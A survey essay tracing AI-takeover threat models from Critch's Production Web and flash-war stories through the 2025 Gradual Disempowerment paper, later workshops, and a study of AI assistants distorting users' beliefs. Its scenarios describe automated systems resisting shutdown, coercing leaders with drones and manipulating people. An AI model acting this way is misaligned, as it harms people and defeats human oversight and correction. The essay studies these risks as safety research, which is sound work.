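Critch defined a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, as a process among many agents that tends to play out no matter which of them carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because when one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front, who mostly choose the route, can change along the way without affecting where the group ends up.

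A process can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a guided tour is robust to many disturbances but not agent-agnostic, because it can continue if a few tourists leave but not if the guide does.

Critch noted that if you want to keep one friend from going to a restaurant with a group, it can be easier to talk the whole group into another plan than to persuade that friend alone. He suspected the same holds for some dangerous processes involving AI. Aligning or shutting down a particular system or company might not stop them, and might even be harder than changing how society is organized. But the restaurant example works because a few words can undo the group's agreement. Competition between companies doesn't depend on an agreement, and a company that is talked out of competing may lose to one that keeps competing.

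Critch placed the problem in mechanism design, the part of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a desired result. He didn't want readers to think of these processes as agents with aims of their own, because he thought that would confuse more than it explained.

### The Production Web

Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web, which he told in several versions. Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even handle some conflicts between them. The tools spread through nearly every industry and sometimes replace chief executives, and companies that hold back start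 to fall behind.

The most automated companies also negotiate and close deals the fastest. Over time, those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything from the right materials, form a small economy that can keep going without outside input. One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

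Each company can loosely be described as maximizing production in its industry, but its actual objective is a huge, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned early in the boom to produce good business results. People can buy a wealth of goods at very low prices. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Antitrust law is little help because it depends on harm to consumers, who appear to be doing very well. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

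By the time people are certain that something is wrong, no one can shut down the companies' facilities, because they are too well defended and too necessary for everyday life. The companies no longer need to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, run down until humans can no longer survive.

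As in Part I of Christiano's story, prosperity hides a loss of control. Christiano blamed the difficulty of measuring what people want, whereas in Critch's story people lose control mainly because they are slow, and a company that waits for a human decision loses business to one that does not.

### Other routes to the same ending

In version 1b, automation starts with engineering. The software firms sell coding assistants, which take over the work of engineers and sometimes of chief technology officers. Some companies then use these assistants to create software that negotiates for them. Automation reaches management later, when a company inside the web builds a tool that decides what to make next and instructs the coding assistants.

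In version 1c, management is again automated first, but some banks automate themselves to handle the flow of transactions, and the web's companies take their business there. Governments also try harder, demanding frequent reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or become less important. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

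All three versions end with the same loss of resources and extinction. The web can become independent only if something outpaces the banks and regulators, but it doesn't matter which company or system does so, or when.

Critch wrote all three versions and had the regulators fail in each, so the repeated ending is not evidence that such an ending is likely. He used the variations to show what makes the stories plausible, suggesting that readers who can easily imagine all three probably can because they find the competitive pressure behind them realistic. Readers who doubt that pressure have the same reason to doubt every version.

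One LessWrong reviewer, who has everyone they mentor read Critch's post, questioned the assumption in nearly all the scenarios that a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change, and does. The reviewer wrote that in practice big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist a change they dislike. They expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these factors.

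### Competition as a control loop

Critch thought that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. In the Production Web, the control loop is competition. If a company keeps its human managers and slows down as a result, faster rivals take its customers. The company then automates or shrinks, and either way a larger share of production goes to companies that work without people.

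Companies may automate management before engineering or the other way round, and banks may automate themselves or give way to automated rivals. In each case the slower arrangement loses out, so someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will tend to replace people without knowing which jobs will go first.

Bostrom's hobbyists lose out to competitors in much the same way. Christiano doubted that this kind of pressure would be strong enough, because he thought a society could protect human interests while sacrificing very little.

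Critch thought some RAAPs could be protective. He praised Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for private regulators that would compete to find good ways of controlling AI risks, and saw it as an attempt to create such a process. He also admired what sociologists call high-reliability organizations, whose routines keep dangerous operations safe no matter who is on duty.

### Two explanations and two remedies

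Critch gave two explanations of how the Production Web could destroy humanity. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents would cause the disaster together, each playing a significant part but none being mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to increase production would lead to processes that gradually excluded humans from control, and finally from existence. He considered the two explanations compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible ways to describe the human body.

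The explanations suggest different remedies. Focusing on the agents means trying to make sure that every AI system and company has a strong enough preference against marginalizing or killing people, while focusing on the process means trying to reduce competition to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with one another. Critch called both approaches valuable and "arguably necessary". He admitted that nobody had worked out what level of competition would be tolerable in any particular industry, or what would convince people there that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

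In the discussion under the post, Critch described the Production Web as a bargaining failure, in which everyone ends up taking part in a system they all think is bad. He said he should have used the term in the stories. This view also explains his advice to new researchers. He thought technology companies already had good reasons to make AI do what they want, so an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could agree to slow down together. He was not asking existing alignment researchers to stop.

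### The same process at high speed

Critch deliberately made some of his stories fast. In a pair he called flash wars, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the system retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, people watch its output and have public instructions to retaliate. In both, a single malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Better detectors would make this less likely, but Critch also counted the policy of deterring threats with threats as a cause, and that policy remains even when people are in charge of the response.

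Version 1d of the Production Web, the "flash economy", takes a little over a year to become unstoppable. On day 1, a company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are run by computer code. The DAOs arrange deals between businesses and take a cut. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 90, many can predict how human institutions will behave, and some go on to influence companies by leaking true information about them through anonymous news sites. By day 150, DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company.

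In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market starts giving away solar-powered houses, and by month 12 it is building 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might object to the fall in house prices receive cars and yachts. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal to rid the world of nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some leaders to encourage them to agree. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. Within months, people realize what is happening, but too late to stop it, and the story ends with the same loss of land, water and oxygen.

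Critch took no position on how fast such a process could happen, and he told readers not to focus on the speed of AI development. A process can be robust and agent-agnostic whether it takes two years or fifty. He thought fast stories might even be easier for computer scientists to study, because machines make more of the decisions in them and researchers can specify those decisions exactly. Critch's thesis therefore doesn't depend on slowness, which was part of Bostrom's definition of a whimper.

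Although the process could run quickly, gradual change became more important to the story when Critch retold it two years later with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is responsible, and uses the Production Web to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. In this version, the companies' objectives are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. At some point the web becomes harmful, but so gradually that people find it difficult to organize against it, and eventually they can't reverse it.

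They also left the ending more open. People must choose when and how to physically shut the web down. At best they succeed but suffer decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. At worst they fight a war against the companies, or die before they can organize a defense.

Critch and Russell compared the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. They used food safety as a model for a remedy. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health, though nobody would notice the lead in a single meal, and the US Food and Drug Administration protects people by testing food and requiring records. They pointed out that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

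### The ideas Critch built on

Critch credited earlier work with describing parts of this danger, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander appears twice in his list. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes what he calls multipolar traps. Someone gains an edge by sacrificing a thing that everyone values, and their rivals must do the same or lose. In the end nobody is ahead and the valued thing is gone. One of his examples is an overcrowded island of rats, where a group that gives up art to spend more time looking for food eventually displaces all the others. Alexander took the name "Moloch" from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and he uses it to answer the question of who keeps a system going when everyone hates it.

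Critch mentioned Alexander's essay separately from the rest because he thought it was less directly connected to AI, although its later sections discuss superintelligence at length. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that could permanently end destructive competition. This is close to Bostrom's singleton, and Alexander knew Bostrom's work. Earlier the same month, in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he had responded to a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about a future in which digital minds compete for bare survival. Bostrom's concern about competition thus reached Critch's circle partly through Alexander, though Critch's list does not include Bostrom. Critch looked for ways to make many competitors cooperate and did not propose putting one agent above them all.

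Alexander also coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving them. In his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, he imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots, each time for good business reasons. Then an automated fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. In the simplest case, one company makes mining robots from steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever even if no one else wanted either product.

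Alexander doubted that this could happen. Companies form to sell to people, or to other companies that sell to people, so he thought a closed loop would have to form by accident. He also expected humans to remain the ultimate shareholders. He acknowledged that accidents do happen, citing two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. But he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build a whole economy around it.

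In Critch's story, companies could form a closed loop of trade without an accident, because fast companies prefer to trade with other fast companies. It is less clear why the human shareholders would stop receiving the profits, and Christiano focused his criticism on that gap.

Critch also drew on the idea of structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that people too often explain harm from AI as either misuse or a technical accident. In one of their examples, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018 even though it had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. More skilled engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. In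 many situations, changing one agent's behavior leaves the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

This is very close to agent-agnosticism, and a footnote in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats one structural idea as essentially the same as Critch's. Critch thought that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had said little about the control loops that keep such situations in place. He found more about persistence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which he read as an account of how society's structure can get stuck with bad results. Being stuck is a form of robustness if it means resisting attempts to get unstuck.

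### Critch's odds

In the comments under Critch's post, Carl Shulman told him he thought that leaders of the major powers would act to prevent their own deaths if honest AI advisers warned them. Critch put at least a 10 percent chance on a race to the bottom this century between two or more cultures, with each giving up more and more control over its technology and accepting less and less safety until humanity unintentionally goes extinct. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 percent at most.

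He presented these as the odds at which he would bet, and did not derive them from a model. He said both had fallen considerably over the previous three years or so, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

By October 2024, Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 85 percent. He assigned 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with general human-level abilities, and the other 50 to a later process he called industrial dehumanization, in which people gradually hand over the economy and die from pollution, depleted resources or war. By these figures, if humanity survived the first danger, it would still have roughly a three in four chance of dying out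 from the second. He expected most of the gradual loss of control to happen in the 2030s.

His explanation had also changed since 2021, when he described competition as enough to produce an outcome that nobody wanted. In 2024, he expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity and to gain power as it proceeded, until they died as well. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive. Different people could still play this part without changing the process, but the process now depends more on what some people want.

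Critch, who had co-founded a healthcare company, hoped that strong industries that serve people, such as farming, education and especially healthcare, would have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. They might also help people keep pace with machines, so that humanity does not go "out with a whimper", as he put it, using the word from Christiano's essay.

A reader commenting on the healthtech post asked whether the two dangers were really separate, since the technology needed for an early loss of control would probably make the slower process redundant. This matters for the 50 percent estimate because industrial dehumanization requires a period of years in which machines can run an entire economy but none uses those abilities to take over more quickly.

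## The 2025 thesis of gradual disempowerment

Christiano and Critch described how companies and AI systems might stop serving people, but said less about why institutions serve people in the first place. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that economies, states and cultures have had to look after people because they could not run without them. As AI takes over the work people do, that need could disappear, and people could lose their influence over all three without any AI system planning to seize power.

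The six researchers posted the 19-page paper on 28 January 2025. In their section on earlier work, they quote Bostrom's 2002 description of a whimper. That July, an 11-page version appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put their conclusion in its title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They kept the thesis but changed a few words in the abstract. They replaced "interests" with "preferences" in describing how institutions drift from what humans want, and "more aggressively" with "more powerfully" in describing how AI may optimize flawed systems. The conference page has the reworded abstract and a summary for lay readers.

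### The six claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the word "aligned" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned if it broadly rewards and produces what people want. The paper's argument has six steps, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Main support |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees this | Asserted as a starting point |
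| 2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought | History, especially of states |
| 3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken | Inference from claim 2, with oil-funded states as a partial precedent and a model of how culture evolves |
| 4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Asserted, by extension from present incentives |
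| 5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen the others | Familiar cases, such as companies that use their wealth to influence laws |
| 6. If they drift together, people will probably lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive | Asserted, since there is no precedent |

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the first claim. The rest of the argument assumes that people can correct mistakes through institutions, so a wrong estimate of how aligned institutions are now would affect all of it. If they are less aligned than claimed, the proposed remedies are less promising, since many of them rely on governments that respond to their citizens. This would not refute the thesis, because institutions that serve people badly can still get worse.

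The thesis also assumes that AI keeps improving while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. The two trends could conflict. If wages collapsed or governments stopped functioning, for example, investment in better AI might disappear too.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting or boycotting a product. Implicit alignment arises without that intention, because the system depends on people. A mine owner who cares only about profit still needs miners healthy enough to work, and a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders, so both have to keep some people reasonably content.

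According to Kulveit and colleagues, people underestimate implicit alignment because no society has ever been without it. It has never guaranteed good treatment. Slave economies, for example, treated the workers they depended on appallingly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still relying on people, but they argue that this reliance set a limit, because people kept some influence and a system that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. With enough automation, that limit might no longer exist.

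The two kinds of alignment also support each other. A government that ignores an election may face strikes, unpaid taxes and desertion from the army, so voters have power partly because the state needs their work, taxes and military service. If the state needed these less, explicit alignment could weaken without any change to electoral law.

### The economy

Labour receives about 60 percent of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, by the paper's figures. The two shares overlap because economists can count GDP as either income or spending, and most people spend the wages they earn. Companies make what people want because most of their customers are people. Workers also influence the economy by striking or refusing to do things they think are wrong.

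Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI may be different because it could compete with people at almost all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Training a person takes years, while a company can copy a good AI worker as often as it likes. Once some companies have replaced their staff, competitors have to follow or lose business. People who expect to be replaced may also invest less in education and training, which would make them even less competitive.

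As wages shrink, companies have less reason to cater to the people who used to earn them. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two possible results. In the first, *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but control a falling share of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people receive 70 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, of which people receive 140. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent, and producers have more reason to please whoever controls the other 860 units. Most people might see nothing wrong, because their lives would be improving.

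In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy as a whole is very rich. Farms and data centres compete for land, energy and water, and an automated company might outbid any farmer. This outcome doesn't follow from the first, because it also requires the cost of necessities to rise faster than people's incomes. People who owned land would gain from higher land prices unless they had already sold or lost it.

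The figures show how much the economy depends on people now. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on a forecast of AI's capabilities and on economic reasoning to say what would happen without that dependence. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, one critic objected that if people own the AI-run companies, they should receive the profits and be able to spend them as they please, even on filling the world with happy lizards. A co-author replied that they had little idea what their own stocks were doing, and that many chief executives didn't seem to understand most of what went on in their companies. The critic agreed, but pointed out that companies still mostly serve their shareholders. If that continued, automation could be a disaster for people without capital and still leave a minority of humans extremely powerful.

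### Culture

The paper's argument about culture uses a model from biology. Beliefs, customs, songs and stories come in many variants, and those that people copy most often become more common. A variant can spread because it is true or useful, or merely because it gets people's attention.

So far, every cultural variant has needed human minds to carry it, which limits how harmful it can be, because one that ruins its carriers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian movement that requires celibacy, have almost died out because they had no children to inherit the faith and eventually attracted too few converts.

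AI could weaken this limit in two ways. First, while people are still the audience, AI systems could write more of what they read, choose what they see and provide much of their company. These systems could try out new variants of ideas faster than people could learn to resist the harmful ones. Second, ideas could pass from one AI system to another with no human in between. An idea that spread this way could harm people without reducing its chances of survival.

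In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important risk in its own right, but he calls it a great point that culture has had to keep people alive and economically productive. The LessWrong critic granted that AI might produce more appealing media and friends, but could not see how this would leave everyone completely deceived about the state of the world.

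Some research bears on the milder possibility that AI might shape human culture. According to Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented an empirical study of "culture lock-in", in which language models influence what people write, and people's writing influences the models in turn, until a certain belief or practice becomes fixed. The idea of a culture that no longer needs human hosts remains an extrapolation from the biological model.

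### States

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration. Rulers who wanted more revenue have often had to give taxpayers a say in return. Soldiers can also refuse to act against the public. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that AI will make governments depend less on their citizens. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages, and use automated weapons and surveillance instead of soldiers and police. AI systems could also draft and apply laws, which might become so complicated that people could not follow them or defend their rights without AI help.

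The paper's main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income from a resource such as oil. A government that can fund itself without taxing its people has less reason to answer to them. In a highly automated country, AI would replace oil as the source of that income.

This comparison is better evidence that people could lose their political influence than that they would become poor. Several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to provide generous public services while giving their citizens little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered oil and has remained one, so resource wealth does not always undo strong institutions. But oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. A state that had automated those jobs too would have less reason to listen to its people than any rentier state has had.

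### How one repair can weaken another system

The fifth claim is that efforts to use some systems to correct another may fail, because power in one system brings influence over the others. If only the economy drifted, voters might pass laws to protect jobs, or changing social attitudes might make it shameful for a company to dismiss its whole staff. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the money on lobbying and advertising. If they win looser rules, they can replace more people and spend even more on influence.

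A fix to one system can also work as intended and still shift the burden to another. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of redistribution. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, so companies still have a reason to serve them. But the government now gets its revenue from the companies, and the citizens whose taxes used to support it have become an expense.

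This would change what the government loses by treating people badly. Today, a government that neglects schools and public health reduces its own future tax revenue. After the change, neglect would mostly save it money, while a dispute with the AI companies could cut off its income. People could still vote, but they could no longer pressure the government by striking or withholding income tax, and most would depend on it for their living. The policy would preserve their influence as consumers but weaken the link between taxation and representation.

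The example describes an incentive, which a government need not follow. A country could also give people shares in the AI companies, so that they received dividends instead of depending on payments from the state. But the state would still have to enforce their ownership, and people would have little to bargain with if it stopped.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues from familiar cases that systems influence one another, but it does not show that the feedback would be strong enough to defeat every attempt at correction. The LessWrong critic asked for "a simple caricature scenario where each step feels plausible", ending with people slowly starving while AI systems colonize the stars in pursuit of values no human shares. The paper has no such scenario. The critic also wondered why, in a democracy, a politician wouldn't win by promising to feed people before building gold statues to AI gods. Another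 commenter doubted that the process could happen if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted.

### Remedies without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, but most of their proposals are ways to preserve it. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ability to own property, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support human participation. A country that adopts these measures alone may fall behind its rivals, as Bostrom warned a society that subsidizes its hobbyists might. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits on AI would need international coordination.

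Other proposals would help people keep up. Democratic procedures could become faster and more representative, and regulators could require AI systems to produce results that people can understand. People might also have AI delegates that represent their interests and negotiate as fast as other machines. Delegates would put their users at less of a competitive disadvantage than a ban would. But they would protect people's explicit influence while taking over more of their thinking, which would make society even less dependent on human minds.

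*Gradual Disempowerment* also calls for research on how to keep a whole civilization aligned with human values, drawing on fields such as ecology and institutional economics. It admits that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and says that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but he did not know of any good solutions either. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by the paper.

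Useful automation and harmful displacement can look alike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three research priorities from the 2025 paper: telling the two apart, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and testing which interventions work. It applies the thesis to armed forces and warns that humans might lose control in steps too small for anyone to notice. Even for military uses alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

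### What the authors did next

In the LessWrong discussion, the author who answered the critic conceded that the paper had not properly explained how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover. The author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely, as a race between AI developers does. On that view, a takeover might happen before the slow process finished, because people who had lost influence would be less able to resist an AI system that sought power. The author thought limits on AI rights were the most important of the safeguards the critic had listed, and expected them to break down first.

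Duvenaud took the argument to a wider public on 4 May 2025 with a *Guardian* essay asking whether people can stop AI from making them obsolete. *G.D. as Capitalist Evolution*, a LessWrong post that cites the essay, defends keeping norms and laws that have lasted for thousands of years. It argues that an abrupt switch to opaque AI systems could destroy what makes those norms and laws robust before anyone notices.

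The authors also began a series of workshops on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organized the first, held on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML. In the announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked which good equilibria would be stable, "if any". An equilibrium here is an arrangement that lasts because no participant has a reason to change it.

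Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a talk on whether goodness can compete with what he called locusts, which want to use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded a distinction from the talk between two disadvantages. Aligned AI may cost more to build and run than other AI. Having values is also a disadvantage in itself, for instance when a moral rule forbids something that would help in competition. Better engineering might remove the extra expense but not the disadvantage of having values.

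Two other speakers disagreed about how competition between states affects their citizens. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on the history of technology and welfare, and argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organization GovAI responded with a model from evolutionary game theory. When the model has only two states, there is an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare. Competition therefore does not always have to erode welfare, but a world of two states is far simpler than the real one.

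In his summary of the workshop, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AI surpasses people but human interests still count. The best available plan seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He worried that the workshop might backfire by making experts look as if they were "calmly handling the situation". In a separate comment, he called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" as a field than work on AI systems that behave well until they can safely turn against people.

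The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists a talk on "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control" by Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. The LessWrong critic had found this kind of detail missing. The organizers announced Christiano and Critch as speakers for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026. Christiano's topic was "A typical, reasonably-good future", and Krueger's, according to the 2026 *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, was how to pause the development of AGI.

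### Disempowerment in single conversations

Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for a smaller form of disempowerment among people who already use AI. The study analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not match their values.

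For example, suppose a town is deciding whether to clear a forest for development. An AI assistant could wrongly tell a resident that the area is scrubland, push the resident into thinking that economic needs should come first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express what the resident believes.

Severe potential for even the most common of these distortions, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did afterward. But they found some cases in which people had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Training AI on such ratings may reward behavior that people later regret.

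In conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed over that time.

None of this measures the loss of influence over whole societies that the 2025 thesis describes. Under the study's definition, someone who sees the world accurately and lives by their own values is not disempowered, even if they have no say in where the world is heading. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of disempowerment could be linked, because people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing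 part of it.

### Ammann's way out

In January 2026, Ammann published the most hopeful of these follow-ups, *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 as co-author. She describes two ways to fail. In "unilateral domination", one AI system or group of people becomes strong enough to impose its will on everyone else. In "competitive erosion", nobody becomes that powerful, but competition gradually eliminates whatever doesn't help people or systems compete. She counts gradual disempowerment as an example of competitive erosion and is seriously worried about both dangers.

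She proposes a way between them, in which a coalition of people and AI systems makes agreements that benefit at least one side and harm neither. People miss many such agreements today because they lack information, do not know exactly what they want, cannot settle on terms, or do not trust one another to keep their promises. AI systems acting as advocates could do much of the research and negotiation, while secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors could help each side check that the other has kept its word. The coalition could then invest in defences against attack and in health, beauty and exploration, which would give others a reason to join.

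If this worked, cooperation would be a competitive advantage. Ammann argues that honesty, respect and pluralism may survive because they help coalitions hold together, and she calls many of the values people fear losing "load-bearing". Bostrom had also suggested that flourishing beings might bargain their way into a winning coalition. He thought such a coalition, if permanent, would be a kind of singleton, whereas Ammann wants one that can last without ruling everyone.

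Bargaining is a problem for her proposal because each side needs something to offer, and according to the 2025 thesis, people will have less and less. Ammann concedes that trade tends to reward each party in proportion to what it already has, but she thinks this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with two units, Bob starts with one, and both double their holdings every year, Bob always has half as much as Alice, but he reaches each level of wealth only a year after she does.

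Ammann's example is reassuring only if growth rates are equal, so it applies to people who can keep pace with AI systems or who have partners willing to share the gains. Bostrom's hobbyists, whose wealth grows at 4.5 percent while their competitors' grows at 5 percent, would be about 11 years behind after a century and 108 years behind after a millennium.

She gives several reasons why powerful AI systems might be willing. Attacking a well-defended coalition would take a lot of resources, the universe has plenty of unclaimed resources, and an advanced civilization would need very few of them to keep humans around. AI systems might also respect existing property rights because they make it easier to deal with one another. But she thinks all this requires AI systems with a basic inclination to cooperate, and a world in which defence is easier than attack. An actor strong enough to overpower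 everyone else could still defeat the coalition. Ammann called the essay an early draft, not a full plan.

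## What the later accounts kept and what they changed

Of the three AI accounts, only the 2025 one cites Bostrom's whimper. All three resemble the 2002 scenario, but the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since people who think about competition can reach similar conclusions on their own.

### Who used the word

*What failure looks like* uses the phrase "going out with a whimper" twice, both times in quotation marks, and pairs it with "going out with a bang". The quotation marks suggest that Christiano borrowed the phrase, either from Bostrom or directly from Eliot, as Bostrom had. Eliot seems more likely, because Christiano used only "bang" and "whimper", the two words in Eliot's line, without Bostrom's "crunch" or "shriek", and because his bang differs from Bostrom's. Bostrom's ends the intelligent life that began on Earth, whereas Christiano's leaves powerful AI systems in place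 and might involve no violence. But Christiano could have known Bostrom's classification and used its words loosely.

A reviewer of Christiano's 2019 essay later connected Part I to "Why Might the Future Be Good?", which Christiano wrote in 2013. According to the reviewer, in both essays Christiano imagines a whole economy taking off and asks how humane it will still be when it can lock in its values. He answered "mostly" in 2013 and "not" in 2019.

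Critch used the word "whimper" in 2024, but not in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He used "singleton" once in that piece, without naming Bostrom, so some of Bostrom's vocabulary had reached him, perhaps second-hand.

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains the word "whimper" once, in its survey of earlier work, where it quotes Bostrom's warning about the evolutionary whimper. Soon afterwards, the survey quotes Christiano's summary of his own story, with an ellipsis where he had written "Going out with a whimper". The paper doesn't mention that both writers used the word. It lists Bostrom under philosophy and Christiano under AI research.

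There is little evidence that Kulveit and his co-authors developed their thesis from the 2002 scenario. They knew the scenario and thought it was related to theirs, but one quotation in a literature survey doesn't show that it was their source.

### The four accounts side by side

| | Bostrom's evolutionary whimper | Part I of *What failure looks like* | Critch's Production Web | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
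| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is lost | The things we value, or most of what they could have become | Human influence over where society is heading | Human control, then human life | Human influence over the economy, culture and states |
| When it starts | After a posthuman civilization has arisen | As present-day institutions adopt AI | As companies automate management or engineering | As AI replaces human labour and thought |
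| What drives it | Selection against agents that spend resources on hobbies | Powerful optimization for proxies | Pressure to produce and trade faster | Competition, and institutions' shrinking need for people |
| Do humans survive? | Not specified; those who keep valued pursuits decline or die out | Yes, at least for a time | No | Possibly not |
| Can people reverse it? | Perhaps never, once it has begun | At first, by improving the proxies | Until the companies are too well defended and too necessary | Only while people keep enough influence |
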